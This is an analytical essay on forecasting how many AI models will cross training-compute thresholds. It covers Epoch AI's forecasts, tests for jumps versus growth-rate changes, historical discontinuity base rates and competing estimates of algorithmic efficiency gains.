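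The historical trend in the number of models near the frontier is weak, and the median since 2010 is three a year. Under a frontier-connected threshold, a regulator could reasonably plan for anywhere from three to sixteen new models a year, though Epoch AI's aggressive scenario has 56 in 2030.

#### Growth in total compute

The April forecast's growth rate of 4.1x a year now looks high. According to Epoch AI, yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips slowed from about 6x in 2023 to 2.5x since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth in total compute capacity at 2.6x. If total compute grew 2.6x a year instead of 4.1x from 2026 to 2028, and the shares stayed the same, every model at the end of 2028 would be trained with about 0.6 OOM less compute, or roughly one year of the forecast's growth.

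If OpenAI and Anthropic keep taking a larger share of total compute, as Epoch AI expects, the largest training runs could keep growing on trend, but less compute would be left for other developers. The first model could then cross a high threshold when forecast, while fewer models than forecast cross it overall.

#### Compute for final training runs

Both forecasts may also assume too much compute for the training runs that produce released models. By Denain and Wu's figures, these final runs may have used only about 5% of OpenAI's total compute in 2025, far below the 30% to 40% that the April forecast assumes for training. A constant error in this share matters less if the rest of the method is calibrated to past model counts, but the forecast will not reflect changes in the true share.

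The models in Epoch AI's median scenario together use about five times as much compute as the largest run, and Epoch AI estimates that training them would take around 50 gigawatts in 2030. The world is expected to have roughly 100 gigawatts for AI by then. Epoch AI considers it feasible for training to use half of that, but that share is about ten times what final training runs seem to have had at OpenAI. The aggressive scenario would need 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely. Epoch AI had already lowered its investment assumptions before making both estimates, because an earlier version needed too much power.

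Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' work. They would then produce more models than the leaders with the same amount of compute. MiniMax fits this pattern, since its share for final runs was more than twice OpenAI's. But the evidence is weak, because Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls by almost half, to about 12%, without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain.

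### How well the methods would have predicted the past

In a backtest, the April forecast's method produced intervals that contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023. This is weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough. If each interval had only a 70% chance of containing the actual count, and the years were independent, all four would still do so 24% of the time. The years are also not independent, because an unusually large or small year changes the cumulative total in all later years. A more serious weakness is that the backtest used the same data that the method was fitted to. A forecaster in 2019 would not have known how developers would divide their compute over the next four years.

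Epoch AI avoided that problem by fitting one version to data through 2022 and another to data through 2019, then using both to predict how many new models in 2024 would be above each of four high thresholds. The first version was off by 5 models on average and the second by 8.5. The second result is fairly impressive, since its data ended before GPT-3 came out.

But the test covers only one year. It also used a simpler method than the forecast, extending the average trend in training compute instead of estimating compute from investment, chips and run length. It therefore didn't test the investment scenarios, which account for much of the difference between 61 and 528 models.

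An average error of 5 models is also hard to interpret without the actual counts, because it would be small for a threshold that 40 models passed but very large for one that only 4 passed. The recorded count for 2024 will probably rise as researchers add models they missed to Epoch AI's database, so a forecast that looked slightly too high in May 2025 could turn out to be accurate or too low.

#### Models missing from the data

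Laws apply to every model that meets their terms, but Epoch AI's forecast covers only notable ones. At least 324 models were above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, about four times the 84 that were notable and had a compute estimate. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP will be about as far below the frontier in 2030 as 10^23 was in 2025. Applying the same ratio to the 235 notable models forecast to be above 10^26 would give a total of more than 900.

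That is probably much too high. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which many companies and universities can afford. By 2030, 10^26 operations might cost $30 million to $50 million, depending on how fast computing gets cheaper. Far fewer organisations could pay that. Epoch AI also counts a model as notable if it cost more than a million dollars to develop, so almost any publicly known model trained with 10^26 operations would qualify.

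Undisclosed compute is a bigger concern. Epoch AI's trend for notable models with compute estimates gives 61 new models in 2025, while its trend for all notable base models gives 88. The gap narrows by 2030, to 140 versus 155, because the number of models with estimates has grown faster since 2010. Together, the two trends imply that the share of models with an estimate will rise from about 70% to 90%. But developers have been disclosing less about compute, so the forecast could be accurate even if the database shows far fewer models than predicted.

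The forecast also counts each new base model only once, however many versions a developer builds on it. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model, for example, because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3. Epoch AI did not model the effects of regulation, so if developers keep some models just under a threshold to avoid legal duties, fewer models will be above it than forecast.

### The record so far

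Epoch AI's latest published list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and runs to about mid-2025. The list and the forecasts don't count exactly the same things. The list includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, and has separate entries for o1 and o3, although OpenAI probably built them on an existing model.

The count would have to grow about 1.6x a year to get from 33 in mid-2025 to the April forecast's 165 at the end of 2028. At that constant rate, it would have been about 42 at the end of 2025 and would be about 66 at the end of 2026. The count would have to rise by an average of 38 models a year, compared with about 14 a year between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2025. The invented example shows that such an increase is possible without any change in the trend, but no published count yet shows whether the increase has happened.

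Epoch AI's median forecast was about 10 models above 10^26 at the end of 2025. Only two models on its list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above that threshold. Grok 4 came out too late for the list. Other listed models may also be over the threshold, so adding up each model's probability of exceeding it is better than counting central estimates. The error sizes are the same as in the earlier calculations for 10^25.

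| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Chance of being above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 37% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Expected number | | 3.5 |

For the forecast of 10 to be right, six or seven models without compute figures would also have to be above 10^26. Candidates include Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, but the total seems more likely to be below 10.

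If fewer models exceed the threshold than forecast, that would fit the shift to reasoning training, which let OpenAI use less compute for GPT-5. Transformer quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, who argued that pre-training was on hold only until reasoning caught up. A shift like this affects the number of models above a threshold more than the size of the largest run, because the number depends on what all the other developers do.

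Epoch AI's median forecast is about 30 models above the threshold by the end of 2026. Its database isn't enough to tell whether the industry is close to that, since Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026. The number of possible runs can be roughly estimated from hardware. If final runs took 5% of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025, the two companies together could complete about 19 runs of exactly 10^26 operations in a year. A single run of 10^27 would use more than half of that compute. Both companies added chips during 2026, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can also train models of this size, but many other developers are still far below the threshold. Kimi K2.5, for example, used about one-seventeenth of it. Reaching 30 by the end of the year is possible, but the largest developers would each have to release many large models. Epoch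 AI's conservative figure of 10 looks closer to the available evidence.

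## Telling a jump from noise or a change in growth rate

The apparent halt in record training runs since Grok 4 could be a real slowdown or a gap in the data. Similarly, any point far from the trend could be a measurement error, a one-off jump or the start of a new growth rate, and each explanation leads to different forecasts of when compute will cross the thresholds.

### Two definitions on one series

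In the invented series from the opening section, the base-10 exponents for the largest run in each of the first eight years were 22.0, 22.5, 23.1, 23.5, 24.0, 25.5, 26.0 and 26.5.

One way to measure a jump, used by AI Impacts, is to count the years of progress it represents at the earlier average rate, on a linear or an exponential scale. The earlier rate was 0.5 OOM a year, so the 1.5 OOM gained in year 6 was three years of progress. One of those years was expected, which makes it a two-year jump.

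The other definition calls a departure a jump if it is far outside the usual scatter and lasts. It takes four steps:

1. Fit a line to years 1 to 5. The slope is 0.5 OOM a year and the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.05 OOM.
2. Extend the line to year 6. It reaches 24.52, and the actual value is 0.98 OOM higher.
3. Work out the standard error of that prediction: 0.05 × √(1 + 1/5 + 3²/10) = 0.075 OOM. The 1 is for the new point's own scatter, the 1/5 for uncertainty in the line's level, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope, since year 6 is three years from the middle of the data.
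4. Check the following years. Years 7 and 8 are also 0.98 OOM above the old line, so the departure lasted.

The year 6 value is 13 standard errors from the prediction. For a line fitted to only five points, a 90% prediction interval extends 2.35 standard errors either way, so this is clearly a jump.

Real data are much noisier. Suppose the runs scatter by 0.2 OOM and each compute estimate has a further error of 0.3 OOM, as in the earlier forecast for 10^28. The combined scatter is then 0.36 OOM, and the standard error of the prediction is 0.52 OOM. The same tenfold jump is only 1.9 standard errors from the line, which is inside the 90% interval.

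The two definitions can give different results. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of AI Impacts' findings, calls a 2008 chess program rating four years ahead of trend "eye-catching" because the best programs' ratings had risen so smoothly, yet the jump fails AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff. In European book production, the data points are fifty or a hundred years apart and the trend is noisy, so even a value a century ahead of the curve isn't very surprising. AI Impacts therefore also judges, subjectively, whether each jump is a clear break from a well-formed trend, and labels it "robust" if it is.

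### Testing for a break

The simplest test is to fit one straight line to the whole series and look at the residuals, the differences between the data and the line, in date order. If the series contains a jump, the residuals form a sawtooth. In the eight-year example, they fall from +0.23 in year 1 to −0.48 in year 5, then jump to +0.35. A lasting rise in the growth rate produces a V shape instead, with the middle of the series below the line and both ends above it.

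Breakpoint regression makes this more exact. The forecaster fits a line that can break at some date, tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A model with a break always fits at least as well as a plain line because it has more parameters, so the comparison needs a penalty for them. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a common choice:

AIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + 2 × parameters

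Here n is the number of points, and a lower score is better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with ln(n), which penalises extra parameters more heavily when there are eight or more points.

| Model of the eight years | Parameters | Squared error | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 0.522 | −17.8 |
| Slope change, no jump | 4 | 0.307 | −18.1 |
| Jump, same slope | 4 | 0.008 | −47.3 |

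The jump model fits much better than the slope-change model. The best-fitting bend in the slope-change model comes just after year 4, before anything unusual has happened, because the model can't jump and so fits the high values from year 6 onward by starting to climb early. If a series really jumped, the break date from a slope-change model can therefore be too early.

#### Too few points

If the data stop at year 6, the jump model and the slope-change model both fit the last point exactly and get the same score, so no criterion can distinguish them. But their forecasts differ by three years. If year 6 was a jump, the series reaches 10^28 in year 11. If it was the start of faster growth, at 1.5 OOM a year, the series gets there in year 8. If the year 6 value was an error and the old trend still holds, the series gets there in year 13.

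One more observation helps a lot, because the jump model predicts 26.0 for year 7 and the slope-change model predicts 27.0. Slowdowns usually take longer to confirm. If growth in training compute fell from 0.7 to 0.4 OOM a year, the gap from the old trend would take 16 months to reach 0.4 OOM, which is two standard deviations if the scatter is 0.2 OOM. With estimation errors included, the gap would take about 29 months to reach two standard deviations.

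#### A date chosen after seeing the data

Searching for the best break date makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate on one date has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm on ten independent dates (1 − 0.95^10). Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A forecaster can estimate it by simulating thousands of series with the same scatter and no break, running the same search on each and counting the false alarms. It is better still to use a date from outside the series, such as the release date of a new kind of model, as long as the forecaster didn't pick that event because of the chart.

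#### Late and revised estimates

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute range from 6.4 × 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^26, a difference of 0.34 OOM. Replacing one estimate with the other could create or remove a small jump. Missing models are a worse problem because they all bias the results in the same direction. A breakpoint regression on the known records would show a sharp slowdown after Grok 4 even if several unpublished runs had kept growth on trend. It helps to rerun the test without the last year of data, and again with plausible values for the missing models.

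### Stockfish in 2020

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tracked the efficiency of Stockfish, a frequently updated open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. It measured efficiency by how much less computation a newer version needed to match an older one. The paper's chart shows a steady rise with small fluctuations and a visible jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted methods based on neural networks.

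This is about as clear as evidence for a jump gets. Frequent updates give many data points before and after the break, and the cause is known independently of the chart. The task also stays the same throughout, which is rarely true of AI benchmarks.

However, this was a jump for only one program. DeepMind had already used neural networks for chess in AlphaZero, so the idea wasn't new to the field. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of the best chess programs. That is compatible with Stockfish's jump, because the AI Impacts data run from 1984 to 2018 and end before Stockfish changed. Stockfish's jump probably wouldn't have met the ten-year standard anyway, because the efficiency series was only seven years old in 2020 and a ten-year jump would have had to exceed all the progress recorded up to then.

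### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Using scores from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

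#### Jump or slope change

On the day the first reasoning models came out, Epoch AI's line for them is at 137.3 and its line for non-reasoning models is at 132.6. This apparent jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the reasoning line was at about 162, while the old line, extended to the same date, would have been near 144. The jump accounts for only about a quarter of that gap of roughly 18 points, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

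A residual check would not have caught the jump immediately. o1-mini scored 136.6, inside the old trend's 90% prediction interval, which reached about 137.7 at the time. Three months later, the full version of o1 scored 142.7, above the upper limit of 139. These figures overstate how well the check would have worked in real time, because Epoch AI fitted the old trend with models released as late as February 2025.

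Epoch AI's first search for a break used data up to December 2025 and gave a different date. It tested 5,000 dates on the 17 models that had set a new record since December 2021, allowing a change in slope but no jump. The best date was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% range for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, fell entirely before the first reasoning models. The date may be this early because the search didn't allow a jump. In the invented series, a fitted curve that couldn't jump also began to climb too soon.

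The same test can include models with a jump. The table gives AIC scores for the 17 records in that older dataset and for the 18 records since GPT-4 in the newer one. Scores are comparable only within a column. In models with a jump, the jump comes in September 2024, and its date counts as a parameter because it was chosen in hindsight.

| Model | Parameters | Records from 2021 to 2025 | Records from 2023 to 2026 |
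|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 43.7 |
| Jump, same slope | 4 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| Slope change, no jump | 4 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Jump and slope change | 5 | 45.0 | 11.2 |

In the newer data, a jump alone scores no better than a straight line, a slope change alone scores far better, and the two together score best. In the older data, a slope change without a jump scores slightly better than the other models. The evidence for faster growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for a separate jump. Faster growth was still less certain in the older data, where the slope change beat a straight line by 5.2 points. That lead would have fallen to 1.2 if the break date had counted as three parameters instead of one, to account for searching for the best date.

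Epoch AI also refitted the models to random resamples of its older data, and the model with a break had the better AIC in 90% of them. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two records, but not how often a series with no break would produce the same result.

Revising the dataset changed the result less than it might have. The older version had a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 132.3 in May 2024, which made it a record just after the supposed break. The newer version has separate entries for the May model, at 127.2, and the September model, at 132.7. Without the misdated entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes the next record, the best-fitting break moves from April to about 10 May 2024, and its lead over a straight line grows slightly, to 6.5 points.

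#### Whether reasoning models caused it

The non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year is an average of two very different years. The record rose by 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11.1 points to GPT-4.5's 137.6, not much slower than the rate for reasoning models. Progress may have already sped up before September 2024, or 2023 may have been an unusually quiet year after GPT-4.

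Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data, predicting the next six months, adding one observation and repeating. This is a stricter test than fitting the whole series at once, because each prediction is scored only on data the curve wasn't fitted to. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures, and the reasoning models' line rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so a sharp break isn't the only explanation. Epoch AI had also seen signs of the acceleration before it chose which curves to test.

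Epoch AI itself says the split isn't clean. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and explicit reasoning within the same few months, so a chart of scores against dates can't separate their effects.

#### Whether the index caused it

The ECI scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and benchmark results determine the rest, so ECI points are not a natural unit like FLOP. If the scale were stretched above 135, a steady trend would look like an acceleration. A second measure with a different unit is therefore a useful check. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's first analysis found that growth in this measure also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024.

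The choice of benchmarks is harder to rule out. The three measures that accelerated (the ECI, METR's measure and an index of mathematics tests) concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

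Progress on tasks with checkable answers most likely did speed up, possibly with a small jump as well. It is unknown whether other abilities sped up as much. None of this required a jump in training compute. GPT-5 set an ECI record even though it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### How often technologies have jumped

If the data don't show whether a surprising point is a jump, the frequency of jumps in other trends can help forecasters judge. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) is the largest survey of how often jumps occur, covering 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives.

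| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Jumps of at least 10 years of progress | 88 |
| Of these, jumps of at least 100 years | 39 |
| Robust jumps of at least 100 years | 14, from 10 events |
| Trends with at least one robust jump of 100 years or more | 12 of 38 (32%) |

The researchers looked for jumps, so these rates are higher than a random sample of trends would give. AI Impacts (2019) reports starting from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and leaving many out for lack of data. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong page, separately counts 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 jumps were large and robust by AI Impacts' standard, which is only an assumption, the share would be 8% of the 50 technologies.

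The rate of jumps also depends heavily on whether it is measured per year or per data point. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The ECI has had 18 records in a little over three years. The yearly rate gives a 0.3% chance of at least one large robust jump in that time, while the rate per data point gives 22%. The two results differ so much because many of the historical trends run for centuries with few observations. Anyone who puts a base rate into a forecasting model has to choose between the two rates.

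Neither rate covers the jumps that matter most for compute thresholds, because a tenfold jump in training compute is far below the survey's ten-year cutoff. The survey can show that huge jumps are uncommon, but it can't give the yearly probability of a tenfold jump.

Grace reports that trends in the size of objects had more than five jumps each, compared with an average of about two for all trends. Size depends partly on how much someone is willing to spend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. By many measures, no larger ship was built for forty years. Training compute is also a kind of size, and AlphaGo Master's isolated record in 2017 fits the pattern. Measures closer to a technology's purpose jumped less often. This suggests that record training compute will jump more often than a broad capability index, although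 the categories are loose.

The number of jumps can also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years of progress when measured against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a hyperbolic one, which gets ever steeper as it approaches a fixed date.

Grace found that in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method may produce part of this pattern. Suppose growth becomes ten times faster and the next data point arrives two years later. AI Impacts' formula counts this as 20 years of progress at the old rate in two years, an 18-year jump, even if growth was smooth at the new rate. Still, a forecaster who sees a jump should take the possibility of faster growth afterwards more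 seriously.

### The argument over sudden gains

The usual reason to expect smooth progress in AI is competition. When many people try to improve something, they tend to find the easy gains early and leave few large ones. Large jumps are therefore more likely in things that few people have tried to improve, or when a much better technology replaces an old one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, expects more abrupt change. His best-known example is human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzbrains and share much of their design, but only humans developed science and industry. On this view, a modest further improvement in AI could have similarly large effects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has debated him, replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or industry, which left room for a large gain, whereas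 AI companies already compete on the abilities that would matter.

Stockfish is evidence against the strong form of Christiano's reply. Its developers had been optimising a single measure for years, and a change of method still produced a visible jump. But the change improved an already superhuman chess program and had no comparable effect outside chess. The jump is therefore evidence that competition doesn't prevent jumps on one task, but only weak evidence about jumps in general ability.

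Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different point in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a line that has been steady for years often continues for another year or two. But they object that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to an important change in the world, which would be true even if every chart were perfectly smooth.

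Grace's account of transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. The first powered aeroplane in 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. But an aeroplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic. By the time one did so in 1919, years of gradual improvement in aircraft speed had made it about four times as fast as the record-holding ship.

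Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles, whose range depends on their speed. Someone tracking the separate trend in rocket speed could have predicted the jump in how fast a weapon could cross the ocean. This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, because people who track the right quantity can see some thresholds coming. But it doesn't help when nobody knows which quantity to track, which is closer to their worry about AI.

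*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, another LessWrong page, considers the idea that AI will be more like large ships and buildings than like lasers or nuclear weapons, because it will mostly consist of scaled-up versions of existing systems. The page notes that building heights followed the underlying technology very poorly. Builders could often have built much higher than they did, so a single ambitious project could break the record by a wide margin.

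### Sudden by date, smooth against inputs

Some jumps disappear when progress is plotted against the resources used to build each model instead of against time. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A developer releases one model a year, trained with 10^24, 10^24.5 and 10^25 FLOP, and they score 50, 55 and 60. The next year, a new data centre lets it train a fourth model with 10^26.5 FLOP, which scores 75. Plotted against time, the score rises by 15 points in one year after rising by 5 points a year, which puts the fourth model two years ahead of the trend. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, all four scores lie on the same straight line.

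If the fourth model had instead reached 75 with 10^25.5 FLOP, it would be 10 points above the line on both charts. Drawing both charts therefore helps show whether the developer used much more compute, as in the first case, or used compute more effectively, as in the second. Of the two, only the extra compute counts toward a legal threshold.

This distinction is central to Google DeepMind's view of AI progress. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. They do not limit how fast progress could be in calendar time, because AI systems that automate research could make the inputs grow much faster. The assumption lets them plan safety measures for the next few increases in scale and test them along the way. It is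 less reassuring for a regulator working to a yearly schedule, since several such increases could arrive within one year.

Using effective compute as the input can make progress look smoother than it was, because researchers often infer efficiency gains from the same kinds of scores they want to explain. If a new method raises a score by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have, they record a tenfold gain in effective compute, which puts the model back on the trend line and hides the jump. Forecasters can avoid this by comparing scores with physical compute, research spending or the number of researchers, which can all be measured without using the scores.

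## How algorithmic and hardware advances arrive, and what they change

In a November 2025 paper, later revised, Gundlach and colleagues measured efficiency by training small models with and without each new method, rather than inferring it from the scores of released models. They found that two inventions account for most of a decade's gains, and that both help large training runs much more than small ones.

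### Where the gains came from

The researchers' first experiments were ablations, which replace one component of a model with an older version and leave the rest unchanged. They tested five kinds of component this way in a small Transformer, including the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) and the encoding of word order. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Most replacements changed the required compute by less than 2x.

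The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, gives 21.7x, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will therefore overestimate progress. Even with published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens included, the total at small scale is below 100x, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000x for 2012 to 2023.

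To explain the gap, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, from about 2 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training would remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a Transformer with the components of 2017. The Transformer's loss falls faster, so its lead grows with compute. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute proportional to

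C^(0.089 / 0.067) = C^1.33

The efficiency gain therefore grows as C^0.33, which means that it roughly doubles whenever compute grows tenfold.

The second invention was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this "Chinchilla rebalancing" cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took so long partly because the mistake wasted little compute until runs became very large, and finding it required many large runs.

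The researchers extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain | OOM | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else in the total | 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360x | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000x is a factor of 6.5, which better data or many small improvements might explain.

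### Why one old invention can look like steady progress

Suppose developers had switched to the Transformer in 2017 and made no algorithmic advances since. Training compute for notable models grows 4.1x a year, or 0.61 OOM, so the Transformer's gain over the LSTM would grow by 0.33 × 0.61 = 0.20 OOM a year, a factor of 1.6. Starting from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 77x in 2017, the gain would pass 1,200x by 2023. A statistician comparing models with the LSTM would see six years of smooth exponential progress in algorithms, although only the size of training runs was changing.

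They calculate that the gain from modern mixture-of-experts Transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM. The gain is a constant 2x relative to a Transformer that uses all its parameters for every token.

Estimates of growth in effective compute usually add 0.43 orders of magnitude a year for algorithms to 0.7 for physical compute. But some of that algorithmic progress happens only because physical compute is growing, and it would stop if training runs stopped getting larger. A forecaster who models a slowdown in physical compute should therefore also lower the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

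Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of the effect from figures in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400x from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155x, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

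The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a fixed 2x, but Forethought cites estimates of 7x at 10^22 FLOP from one paper and 20x at 10^20 FLOP from another. The estimates differ in size, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

### How far small experiments can be trusted

The largest of these experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17. Extrapolating to 2023 therefore extends the curve by more than four orders of magnitude, and reaching GPT-4's scale extends it by another three. Anson Ho, who co-authored the 22,000x estimate, raises this objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He also notes that scale dependence could change with scale.

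Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total depends on the difference between the two designs' exponents. Making the difference 25% larger or smaller, while still requiring the curves to match the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Without that requirement, the range is 17x to 2,160,000x. The LSTM results are the less reliable side of the comparison, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might make them look less inefficient.

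The paper's revision also indicates how uncertain the total is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still uses the first version's total of 6,930x, of which 2,700x came from scale-dependent changes. The revised total is about half as large, but the scale-dependent share fell only from 89% to 88%, so the finding that a few inventions dominate is more robust than the total. Tadepalli also calculates that the part that doesn't depend on scale, a gain of 2.6x over eleven years, grew only about 9% a year.

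The experiments leave out improvements in data, which might be the largest source of recent progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training datasets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newest design and dataset together were about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, a gain of 1.57x a year. If the two separate gains had multiplied, the total would have been 44x.

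Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of much design work. Many changes keep training stable or save memory, which helps physical compute grow by making larger runs possible but does not improve capability at fixed compute.

### Estimates from 1.6x to 60x a year

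Estimates based on recently released models are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours restraining AI development, estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median slope is 16× a year. An average using weights the author chose by judgement is about 60×.

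| Estimate | What it covers | Growth a year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Designs and data, 2019–2025, small models | 1.57x | 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly designs, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1x | 3 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 28 months |
| Ho's best guess | All training | 10x | 12 months |
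| MIRI, median | Released models, 2023–2025 | 16x | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Released models, 2023–2025 | 60x | 7 months |

Barnett, also of MIRI, gives the range as 3x to 60x a year in *The Closing Window* (2026). Most of these researchers would accept a wide range. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2x to 50x, and MIRI forecast 20x for the following year, with an interval from 2x to 200x.

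Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The low estimates leave out reasoning training, while the high ones include some of it, as well as gains from distillation. According to Ho, DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps followers catch up with less compute but doesn't help the leader, who has no better model to learn from. Leaving out the compute used to train the original model also makes the saving look larger.

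Data problems also affect the high estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and, on the estimates Ho used, a fifth of the compute. If a fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author agrees that the compute estimates for models such as Grok are weak, but says that capability levels without those models still show gains of 16x to 26x a year. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

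The older statistical estimate also has a weakness, because it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The estimate is too low if the developers with the best methods also run the largest models, and too high if they run smaller ones. Ho reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

Ho also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10x a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. With growth of 2.7x a year, they would be about 350 times as efficient. Ho concludes that better data and gains that depend on scale must explain much of any higher figure, though he isn't sure they are enough.

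#### The sizes of individual advances

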